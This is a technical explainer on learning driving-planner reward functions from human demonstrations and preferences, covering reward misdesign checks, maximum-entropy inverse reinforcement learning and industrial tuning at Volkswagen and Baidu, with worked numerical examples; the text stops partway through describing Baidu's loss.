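# Learning driving planner rewards from demonstrations and human preferences

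## What a planner's reward is and why engineers try to learn it

An automated vehicle's planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's motion for the next few seconds. It compares trajectories, which are timed sequences of positions and speeds. Many planners score each trajectory with a reward function, and the vehicle drives the one with the highest score. Engineers often write a cost function instead, which reverses the sign, so the vehicle drives the trajectory with the lowest score.

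Engineers usually set the reward function by hand. Since the 2000s, researchers have also tried to learn it, at first from recorded human driving, later from people's comparisons of trajectories, and recently from the judgments of AI models that take in images and text. They want to avoid reward misdesign, in which the function ranks driving differently from how the people in and around the car would rank it, so a planner can maximize its reward perfectly and still drive badly.

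### How a planner picks a trajectory

*RACP* (2024), a paper on planning under uncertain predictions, describes a common planning method. The planner samples a set of end states, such as holding the current speed, yielding or changing lane, and computes a trajectory to each. It discards the trajectories that break fixed constraints, scores the rest with a user-defined cost function, and picks the one with the lowest cost.

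*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces PDM-Closed, an entirely rule-based planner that works this way. It generates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions across the lane. It simulates each candidate four seconds ahead, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity, and scores the result for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The car follows the highest-scoring candidate, but brakes hard if even that one would collide within two seconds.

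The score depends on features, which are measured properties of a trajectory, such as jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) and the gap to the car ahead. In the simplest reward functions, the score is a weighted sum of the features, where each weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts.

Take a car that comes up behind a slow vehicle. Suppose its planner measures two features on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better: closeness, meaning how near the car gets to other vehicles, and delay, meaning how much time it loses. The reward is

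reward = −(closeness weight × closeness + delay weight × delay)

and the planner has three candidates.

| Trajectory | Closeness | Delay | Reward with weights 2 and 1 | Reward with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its distance | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| B follows closely | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| C squeezes past | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 |

The car drives trajectory A if closeness counts twice as much as delay, and C if the weights are swapped. The choice changes where the weights are equal, and at that point all three trajectories score the same. Changing the weights on closeness and delay from 1.1 and 1 to 1 and 1.1 is therefore enough to make the car squeeze past instead of hanging back.

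No pair of positive weights gives B the single highest score, because its feature values lie on the straight line between those of A and C. An engineer who wants the planner to choose B has to change the features or add a rule. One change that works is squaring closeness, so that an increase in closeness lowers the score more when closeness is already high. With both weights at 1, B then scores −0.76, compared with −0.84 for A and −0.91 for C. A safety filter, a set of fixed rules that discards unsafe trajectories whatever their score, can also lead the planner to choose B. If the filter removes every trajectory with closeness above 0.8, C is discarded, and B has the highest remaining score with weights of 1 and 2.

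Current planners contain numbers like these. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner and uses a scoring function to choose between their proposals. A verifier first discards any proposal with a predicted at-fault collision in the next two seconds. In the score for the remaining proposals, time to collision has a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2, and further factors lower the total for leaving the road or driving against traffic. The paper justifies this order by describing time to collision as the most immediate safety signal, progress as the main objective and comfort as a tie-breaker. These reasons support the order of the weights but not their exact values, since weights of 6, 5 and 1 would fit them too.

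Planners with hand-written cost functions do well on benchmarks. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) ran sixteen textbook planners on the perception outputs of UniAD, a model that maps camera images to a trajectory and includes its own learned planner. The test was a photorealistic closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's choices affect the situations it meets next. Nine of the sixteen beat UniAD's planner, and the best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. But a benchmark score is itself a hand-written reward. Dauner and colleagues say that their scoring function closely resembles the metric of the benchmark they tested it on. A high score in such a case shows that the two hand-written functions agree with each other, but not whether either agrees with people's judgments of driving.

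### What Knox and colleagues found in published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) looked directly for such disagreement. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a program learns a policy (a rule that turns situations into actions) by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They examined ten closely. Only one of the ten had fully specified its problem in print, and they obtained the missing details of the other nine by writing to their authors.

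This work produced eight sanity checks for reward functions. A function that fails any of the first five has a fault, such as a loophole that a learned policy can exploit or a desired outcome that the function leaves out. Failure on the last three is a warning. Two of the checks compare the function's ranking with people's, and an engineer can run both with pencil and paper.

The preference-ordering test checks whether a reward function gives a higher total to the one of two trajectories that people clearly prefer. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that any appropriate set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the drive that crashed the higher total.

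The reward published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows how this happens. It adds 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained, and it subtracts 2 for fully leaving the lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the drive that crashes halfway collects 501 points by the survey's calculation, while the parked car collects 0 and a successful trip 1,003.

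The indifference point measures how much crash risk a reward function accepts. Somewhere between certain failure and certain success lies a probability of success, p, at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

total when parked = p × total for success + (1 − p) × total for a crash

Knox and colleagues give an example in which a drive's total reward is −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for success. If the probability of success, p, is 0.25, the car arrives once for every three crashes and scores the same on average as a car that stays parked. On a one-kilometre route, that is one collision every 0.83 km, assuming each drive that crashes covers half the route.

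Only the two reward functions that passed the ordering test have an indifference point in this sense. It is 0.11 km per collision for the function written for crossing intersections and 1.02 km per collision for the one written for driving through crowds. The second function was the most cautious of the nine, but its indifference point still allows 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometer as the survey's estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

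Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds to calculate these figures. They also did not discount later rewards, though nearly all the papers do so in training, and one of the nine functions came from a racing video game. They expect the qualitative result to hold under other assumptions. This is easy to confirm for the CARLA reward, because under their formula the crash scores higher than the parked car on a route of any length.

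One argument for lenient collision penalties is that, under a harsh penalty, a program that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it gathers no more experience. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

The survey is indirect evidence about planners. It treats reward functions and planning costs as equivalent but does not review the costs that planners use, and a verifier like the one in Mosaic rules out many crashes before any weight applies. The survey's finding about how rewards are designed applies more readily to planners. All eight author teams that described their design process had written a linear reward function and then changed its weights or features by trial and error until the trained policy satisfied them. Weights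 chosen this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and scenes that the designer worked with.

Look tuned his planners' weights by random search on one dataset, then used them unchanged in a photorealistic simulator. There, the planners that search for a speed profile along a fixed path barely accelerated from their starting speed and completed little of the route.

Choosing the features is no easier. Knox and colleagues consider an obvious measure of progress, the share of the route completed. It gives the same expected score to a car that always stops halfway and to a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others, though they would much prefer the second for their own commutes. Practice has changed little since, at least in research on reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the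 CARLA simulator, still finds researchers relying on sparse or poorly shaped rewards and comparing only a few handcrafted variants.

### Where a learned reward comes from

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that rule-based rewards take little computation and are easy to reproduce, but often miss whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well timed. Passengers notice these things at once, which suggests learning the reward from people's behavior or judgment.

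Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possible sources, and three of them matter for driving.

- Demonstrations are recorded stretches of human driving. If drivers behind slow vehicles mostly do A, a closeness weight above the delay weight would explain it.
- Comparisons come from preference queries, which ask a person which of two trajectories is better. In the example above, a person who prefers A to C has implied that closeness should weigh more than delay, and a single answer has ruled out half of the possible weightings.
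- Machine judgments come from large pretrained models. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can score a trajectory or state a preference in a person's place.

Engineers call a function fitted to such judgments a reward model, and it is usually a neural network. But a network can score trajectories without learning a reward this way. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), networks learn to predict the components of a benchmark score whose rules people wrote by hand, and the car follows the candidate trajectory with the highest predicted total.

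Imitation learning, one of two quite different methods that can use demonstrations, trains a policy to copy what the driver did. Yang and colleagues write it as a minimization problem in which the goal is to find the policy whose outputs differ least, on average, from the driver's recorded responses to the same observations. The procedure uses no reward. Small errors can add up, since each one takes the car a little further from the situations in the recordings. The measure of difference also doesn't capture some faults, because two trajectories can be equally far from the driver's even if one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason.

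Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates a reward function that would explain the driver's choices. Maximum-entropy IRL, for instance, assumes that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. If the recordings mostly show a driver hanging back, imitation learning produces a policy that hangs back in similar situations. With IRL, a planner can apply the estimated reward weights to trajectories that no driver demonstrated, such as those on a road with a second lane, although the estimate may not hold there.

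Usage varies on whether imitation learning includes IRL. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides imitation learning into IRL and copying, which it calls behavior cloning. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, likewise covers both in a chapter on imitation learning. The narrower usage, which limits imitation learning to copying, separates the methods that yield a reward from those that do not.

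Learning a reward still takes some manual design. According to Knox and colleagues, these methods have traditionally learned only the weights on features that someone chose beforehand, though neural networks could avoid that limit. Checking the learned reward is harder. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences over trajectories, but warns that the metric can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. The sanity checks also apply to learned rewards, but Knox and colleagues claim only that they provide a partial evaluation. They see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, which nobody knows for driving. They consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly in an application where errors can kill.

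## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Any method that infers a reward from driving needs a standard for when the reward explains the driving well enough. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proposed that the learned policy should produce the same average features as the human driver, and later work on driving kept this standard. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

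### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver is trying to maximize a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. The average reward of any policy is then the same weighted sum of its average features. Suppose two drivers who often come up behind slow vehicles both average 0.39 for closeness and 0.61 for delay. With weights of 2 and 1, each has an average penalty of 1.39, and their penalties would also be equal under any other pair of weights.

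A policy that matches the expert's average features therefore earns as much reward as the expert, even if the weights remain unknown. A near match gives a near tie: if the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and the two sets of features lie within a distance ε of each other, the rewards differ by at most ε. (Abbeel and Ng use feature totals over a whole drive, in which later moments count for less, but the argument is the same.)

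Their algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Pick an arbitrary policy and measure its features.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The designer can then inspect the collection and pick a policy, or the car can draw one at random before each drive, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's.

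Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated three-lane highway. The car could steer into any lane or off the road on either side. It travelled at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Fifteen features recorded which lane or verge the car was in and how far away the nearest car in its lane was. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous.

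The algorithm copied the dangerous styles as readily as the careful one. When the demonstrator prioritized avoiding collisions, the collision feature averaged 0 in the demonstration and 0.0001 under the learned policy. When he tried to hit as many cars as possible, the averages were 0.117 and 0.133. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the destructive one. In a third style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, which also led to crashes. The collision weight for that style was close to zero, at 0.009.

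These weights make sense, but Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory gives no guarantees about them. They also selected each policy by inspection and judged the likeness by eye, because the experiment had no true reward to score against. The result still shows that feature matching counts a policy as a success if it hits cars as often as a destructive demonstrator does. More data would not change this, because the guarantee refers to the expert's own reward.

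### Why the probability is exponential in the cost

Matching averages does not determine how often the car should drive each trajectory. Suppose a driver meets ten slow vehicles and keeps their distance (A) six times, follows closely (B) three times, and squeezes past (C) once. This driver's averages are the 0.39 and 0.61 used above. A model that chooses A 73% of the time and C 27% of the time has practically the same averages but never chooses B. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) give a more extreme case in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*. If a driver covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model can match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that one.

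In a companion paper, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this ambiguity by choosing the matching distribution with the most entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

entropy = −sum over all trajectories of P(trajectory) × log P(trajectory)

The most even distribution favours no trajectory more than the demonstrated averages require. For the ten slow vehicles, it assigns about 62% to A, 25% to B and 13% to C. These shares differ from the driver's 60%, 30% and 10% because the method matches average features, not the share of each trajectory.

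The formula for these probabilities follows from a standard constrained maximization. The entropy has to be as large as possible while the expected closeness and delay equal the demonstrated ones and the probabilities sum to 1. Each constraint contributes a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint pulls on the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

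log P(trajectory) = −(closeness multiplier × closeness + delay multiplier × delay) − constant

The bracket has the form of the planner's cost function, and the two multipliers are its weights. Taking the exponential of both sides gives

P(trajectory) = exp(−cost) / Z

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all available trajectories. Dividing each trajectory's exp(−cost) by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal costs are equally probable, and a trajectory whose cost is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

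The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map, where a left turn always leads to the same street. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior. This assumption suits route choice better than driving in dense traffic, where a driver may hold back because the next car is unpredictable.

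### One learning step

To learn the weights, an engineer looks for those that make the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible. By the formula above, the quantity to maximize for a single demonstration is

log P(demonstration) = −cost of the demonstration − log Z

A slightly higher closeness weight has two effects on this quantity. It raises the cost of the demonstration in proportion to the demonstration's closeness, which lowers the log probability. It also shrinks Z, because every trajectory now costs more, and this raises the log probability in proportion to the average closeness of all the trajectories, each counted by its current probability. That average is the model's expected closeness. The same holds for every other weight, so

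gradient = model's expected features − demonstrated features

If the model expects more closeness than the driver showed, closeness has to cost more. (In papers that write the method with rewards, the two terms change places and the step is the same.)

In the example of the car behind the slow vehicle, both weights start at 1. All three trajectories then have a cost of 1, so each has a probability of 1/3. The model's expected closeness is the average of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.567, and its expected delay is 0.433. If the human chose A, with closeness 0.2 and delay 0.8, the gradient is (0.367, −0.367). A step of size 1 changes the weights to 1.367 and 0.633.

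| Trajectory | Closeness | Delay | Cost before | Probability before | Cost after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its distance | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| B follows closely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 0.32 |
| C squeezes past | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 0.26 |

If the human had chosen B, the weight on closeness would have fallen from 1 to 0.967, because B comes a little closer than the average of the three. The size of this change depends on which alternatives the engineer includes. Without C, the model's expected closeness would be 0.4, and choosing B would have lowered the weight by 0.2, six times as much.

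Repeated steps reach the best weights without getting stuck at a local optimum, at least where each action has only one possible outcome. The gradient is zero at those weights, so the model's features match the driver's and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. If the driver chose A every time, no finite weights would produce an exact match, and the gap between the weights would keep growing. Engineers usually add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, and it also stops this growth.

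Z is the hard part of the calculation because a city has too many possible routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues compute the sum recursively, working backwards from the destination and forwards from the starting point. For a vehicle's planner, positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible trajectories. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) instead sums over a limited set of candidate trajectories generated from the driver's starting position.

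They justify this by assuming that a driver imagines several trajectories, anticipates how each would turn out, and picks one with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. On recorded highway traffic, they found that the results depended on predicting how the surrounding vehicles would react, including whether those vehicles would have to slow down for the driver's car. An error in that prediction gives the rejected candidates the wrong features, which leads to errors in the learned weights.

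### What the taxi data showed

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They logged the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience. The researchers matched the logs to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split the logs into about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403.

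The demonstrations were routes through a city, and the position logs, with a reading every 6 to 10 seconds, don't show following distances. The method's 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with different numbers of lanes, as well as the turns of each kind. The model learned a single set of weights for all the drivers. The weights, converted into time, included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

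In the main test, each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination. The simplest comparison model assumed that drivers take the fastest route. Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a clear margin, which is a problem when drivers are inconsistent and no such weights exist.

The closest competing model, which is action-based, gives each turn at an intersection a probability based on the cost of the best route after that turn. A route's probability therefore depends on where it branches off from other routes. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them start along the same street. The action-based model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

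| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Routes at least 90% correct | Average log probability of the drivers' routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum-entropy model's lead is statistically significant on every measure. The lead over the best rival is only about one percentage point of distance matched and two points of nearly correct routes, compared with six and ten over the fastest route, so most of the improvement in route prediction came from learning the costs at all. The maximum-entropy formula's advantage is clearer in the last column, where a gap of 1.06 means that the model typically gave the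 drivers' actual routes almost three times the probability that the action-based model did.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same team added features for time of day, day of the week, congestion, accidents and closures, and one for each road segment. They also reversed the split, training on 80% of the routes. The share of distance predicted rose to 82.6% and the share of nearly correct routes to 61.0%. Because several things changed at once, these figures do not isolate the effect of the new features. A separate test of predicting the next turn comes closer. The model predicted 91.0% of turns correctly without the information on time and traffic and 93.2% with it. The best model based on how often drivers had taken each turn before predicted 86.2% correctly.

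All these tests measure how well a model predicts taxi drivers' routes. Ziebart and colleagues chose prediction because the quality of a recommended route is hard to assess, and their results do not show that passengers would prefer the predicted routes. One group's weights also may not suit other people. When the team asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, no route got more than eight votes in any of the six situations described. Huang and colleagues found that highway drivers differ too, since a separate reward for each driver predicted trajectories better than one reward for everybody.

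### Human error as random noise

No driver always picks the trajectory with the lowest cost. The formula exp(−cost)/Z allows for this by treating departures from the best choice as random noise, with a trajectory's probability falling exponentially as its cost rises. Researchers call this assumption noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality.

The overall size of the weights then measures how consistent the driver is. With weights of 2 and 1, the model assigns probabilities of 46% to A, 31% to B and 23% to C. Weights of 20 and 10 keep the same trade-off between closeness and delay but raise the probability of A to 98%. A planner that drives the lowest-cost trajectory chooses A in both cases.

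A planner can therefore drive better than the people it learned from, if their departures from A really were mistakes. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) instead assumes that drivers always choose optimally and appear random only because the observer cannot see everything that matters to them. It derives maximum-entropy IRL as a special case. For example, a driver might squeeze past slow vehicles only when a passenger is late. If no feature records the passenger's hurry, the algorithm cannot distinguish these choices from mistakes, and a planner that always drives A ignores a good reason for C. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the variation their model does not explain to unobserved influences on route choice.

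Random slips do limited harm because they average out over many demonstrations, but systematic errors persist. For example, a driver might have true weights of 2 on closeness and 1 on delay, but perceive every vehicle as half as close as it is. This driver sees a closeness of 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.45 for C, so all three seem to have a cost of 1. The driver therefore makes the same choices as someone with accurate perception and equal weights. The algorithm would infer equal weights however many drives it received, and a planner using those weights with accurate sensors would accept smaller gaps than the driver wants.

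In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much such errors can distort inferred rewards. They simulated people with various biases, such as excessive optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness, so that they could compare the rewards an algorithm inferred from behavior with the true ones. When the algorithm treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its estimate could be worse than its guess before seeing any behavior.

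In the same simulations, if the algorithm had the right model of a person's bias, it often learned more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving scene, a rational driver behaved the same way whether he preferred high or low speed. A short-sighted driver who liked speed started to pass on the right, while one who preferred to go slowly stayed in the lane, so their behavior revealed the preference. Even a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked better than assuming random noise.

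To use this result, an engineer would have to know which errors real drivers make. The researchers knew the errors in their simulations because they had chosen them. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the relationship between people's preferences and their behavior is much more complex than any of the standard models, including Boltzmann rationality. They analyze mathematically how far a demonstrator's behavior can depart from each model before someone using that model draws wrong conclusions about the reward. For a driver, the answer depends on whether the errors resemble random noise or habits.

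### Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network

A weighted sum can fail even when the driver makes no errors. Suppose the driver behind the slow vehicle always chooses B, which no pair of positive weights can make the single best trajectory. Maximum-entropy IRL still finds weights that match B's closeness of 0.6 on average, but they give A a probability of 28%, B 34% and C 38%. A planner that drives the most probable trajectory would always choose C and squeeze past, which the driver never did. The method guarantees this match only if the car draws its trajectories at random with those probabilities.

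Squaring closeness by hand would solve the problem in this example. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) uses a neural network to find such transformations. The network takes the features of each location and outputs its reward, and the probability of a path remains exponential in its total reward. During training, the algorithm first compares how often the demonstrator visited each location with how often the current model predicts visits there. Where the demonstrator went more often than predicted, the reward should rise. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, then computes how to change the network's weights to achieve this. With a single linear layer, the procedure reduces to the original method.

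Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on small artificial grids with computer-generated demonstrations, in which 30% of the actions were random. In one test, every cell was red or blue, and a cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3×3 square centered on it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the colors can express that rule. The network reconstructed the rewards accurately, while the linear method did not. In an easier test, the network needed more demonstrations than an existing nonlinear method to do equally well.

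A year later, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) used real driving data in *Watch This*. They recorded 13 people driving a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes in England, and took over 25,000 stretches of about 15 metres from more than 120 km of driving. The network turned laser measurements of the ground into a cost map, which the researchers compared with the hand-made cost function their vehicles used at the time.

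The researchers set each function's threshold strictly enough to reject every path in a set of artificial collisions. At that setting, the hand-made function also rejected 44% of the paths that people had safely driven, and the best network rejected 21%. When a laser scanner was tilted by one degree from its assumed angle, phantom obstacles appeared in front of the cart. The hand-made function then rejected 97% of the drivable paths. The network rejected 53%, because it could learn from the demonstrations that people drove straight through the phantoms. These results may somewhat overstate how well the network performs, because the researchers randomly assigned partly overlapping stretches to training or testing, so some test stretches probably shared ground with the training data.

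A simpler network predicted the drivers' paths better than the hand-made function did, but it rejected every drivable path at the same threshold. Huang and colleagues kept a weighted sum for their highway model so they could read each driver's preferences from the weights. They also warn that a network may generalize less well.

All the networks in the golf-cart study blurred the costs around obstacles. Most drivers kept to the middle of the path, so the demonstrations contained little information about the ground near its edges, where a planner most needs accurate costs. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest also training on artificial collisions to provide examples of what drivers avoid.

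## Tuning an existing planner from recorded drives at Volkswagen and Baidu

Volkswagen and Baidu already had working planners when they turned to inverse reinforcement learning. Each wanted to set its planner's reward function from recorded human drives and leave the rest of the software unchanged. Tuning the function by hand is slow. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes how an expert tunes it on simple scenes, moves on to harder ones and retunes whenever the planner does badly. Evaluating a single set of parameters can take thousands of driving scenarios.

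To use the maximum-entropy method, a planner team has to compute or approximate the partition function Z, the sum that normalizes exp(−cost) into probabilities.

### Sampled candidates in place of Z

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) writes Z as an integral over every trajectory with the same start and goal. In general, nobody can compute this integral exactly. Dividing the motion into steps doesn't help much, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With 20 possible actions at each of five steps, there are already 3.2 million trajectories.

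The usual solution is to generate a manageable set of candidates and sum exp(−cost) over only those. The learning step stays the same, but its result now depends on the sampler. In the example of the slow vehicle, with both weights at 1, a demonstration of B slightly lowers the closeness weight, because B's closeness of 0.6 is just above the average for A, B and C. If the sampler produces three near-copies of C, that average rises to 0.7, and the same demonstration raises the weight.

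Wu and colleagues counter this by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. For cars driving freely through a roundabout, this cut the average distance between predicted and recorded positions from 26 to 21 centimetres. For cars merging into traffic, the distance changed little (6.7 centimetres without resampling, 7.2 with it), but the recorded trajectories became more probable.

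Another approach replaces the whole sum with the single best trajectory under the current weights. Wu and colleagues attribute it to Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, who used it in 2015 to learn individual driving styles on highways. This approach can move a weight in the wrong direction. With weights of 2 and 1, the best trajectory is A, with a closeness of 0.2. If a driver averages 0.39, the method lowers the closeness weight because the driver's average is higher than A's closeness. The full sum gives an expected closeness of 0.48, which is above the driver's average, so using it would raise the weight.

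The shortcut suits how a planner uses the weights, since a planner also drives only the best trajectory. If training succeeds, that trajectory has the driver's average features, so the car doesn't have to pick trajectories at random to match them.

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of estimating Z on recorded roundabout traffic. They trained on 80 free-driving trajectories and 150 pairs of merging vehicles, and tested on other trajectories from the same places and on roads with a different layout. The table gives the average distance to the human trajectory in metres.

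| Stand-in for Z | Free driving, same road | Free driving, new road | Merging, same road | Merging, new road | Training time, free driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 minutes |
| Approximation around the human's trajectory | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 minutes |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 30 hours |
| Trajectories from a learned policy | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 minutes |

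The last method is at a disadvantage here. It has to learn its own features with a neural network, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets may have been too small for that. The other three used four to six hand-picked features. (Naumann, Sun and colleagues devoted a separate study to feature selection in 2020.)

The learned weights also depend on which paths the sampler leaves out. In the merging scenes, longitudinal acceleration received a weight of 1, while the two features for the gap to the other car received 0.007 and 0.022, although all the features had the same scale. The gap weights are probably small because the sampler proposes only collision-free paths, so the weights don't have to capture crash avoidance, and not because drivers hardly care about the gap. A planner that used these weights with a sampler that also proposed paths with collisions could drive dangerously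 close to other cars.

### Volkswagen's 4,000 candidates

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) did not need a separate sampler, because Volkswagen's planner already generates candidate trajectories. In each planning cycle, the planner tries many combinations of acceleration and steering from the car's current state and calculates where each leads. It repeats this from the resulting states until it reaches its planning horizon, dropping redundant states with low rewards to limit their number. About 4,000 trajectories remain on average, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. The car follows the one with the highest reward among those that satisfy the planner's fixed constraints.

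The reward is a weighted sum of 12 features. Seven describe the car's motion, such as its acceleration, jerk and difference from its target speed. The other five describe its relation to the road, such as its distance from the lane center and the curb, and whether it is in a conflict area like a zebra crossing. An expert sets how much later moments count compared with earlier ones, and the algorithm does not change this.

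Z is the sum over the 4,000 candidates. The human's recorded path almost never matches a candidate exactly, so the algorithm measures how far each candidate lies from the recording in position and heading, and treats the closest one as the demonstration. If even that one is too far away, the algorithm leaves the planning cycle out of the training data.

Projection ensures that the planner can drive the trajectory it has to imitate. It also makes the demonstrations depend on the weights used to generate the candidates, since those weights affect which states the planner keeps. The projected demonstrations were on average 7% closer to the human drive with an expert's weights than with random weights. Rosbach and colleagues suggest regenerating the candidates as the weights improve.

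They trained separately on straight and curvy road segments, starting once from random weights and once from an expert's weights. They then measured how far the planner's chosen trajectory was from a human drive on separate test segments.

| Starting weights | Change in mean distance, straight segments | Change in mean distance, curvy segments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −73% | −43% |
| Expert-tuned | −22% | −4% |

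Each percentage compares the learned weights with the initial weights. A planner with random weights drives badly, so the reductions of 73% and 43% show that the method can find sensible weights without an expert's help. Only the 22% and 4% reductions measure improvement over expert tuning. There was hardly any improvement on curves, although the distance varied less from one planning cycle to the next.

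Even the 22% gain may come partly from specialization, because each learned reward function was fitted to one type of road, while the expert had tuned a single function for driving in general. An expert could have tuned separate functions too. Rosbach later took specialization further in his doctoral thesis, where a neural network takes all the sampled trajectories as input and predicts a reward function for the current situation.

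The test scenes were also easy. The team recorded them in static environments, with object recognition and the prediction of other road users' intentions switched off. The learned weights therefore don't cover how much room to leave a cyclist or when to yield, and Rosbach and colleagues expect engineers to tune features for such behavior afterwards, relative to the 12 basic ones. During playback, the software reset the car to the human's recorded position after every planning cycle, so the planner never had to recover from its own errors, such as a slight drift towards the curb, as it would have to in closed-loop simulation or on the road.

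### Baidu's comparisons with random trajectories

Baidu's method does without Z altogether. Fan and colleagues assume that, in any given scene, a human's drive ranks near the top of all possible trajectories. Their algorithm generates random trajectories for each recorded scene and adjusts the cost function until the human's drive costs less than they do. Written with costs, each comparison starts from

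difference = cost of the human's drive − cost of the random trajectory

If the difference is positive, the human's drive ranks below the random one, and the whole difference counts toward the loss. If it is negative, the ranking is already right, and only a twentieth of the difference counts.

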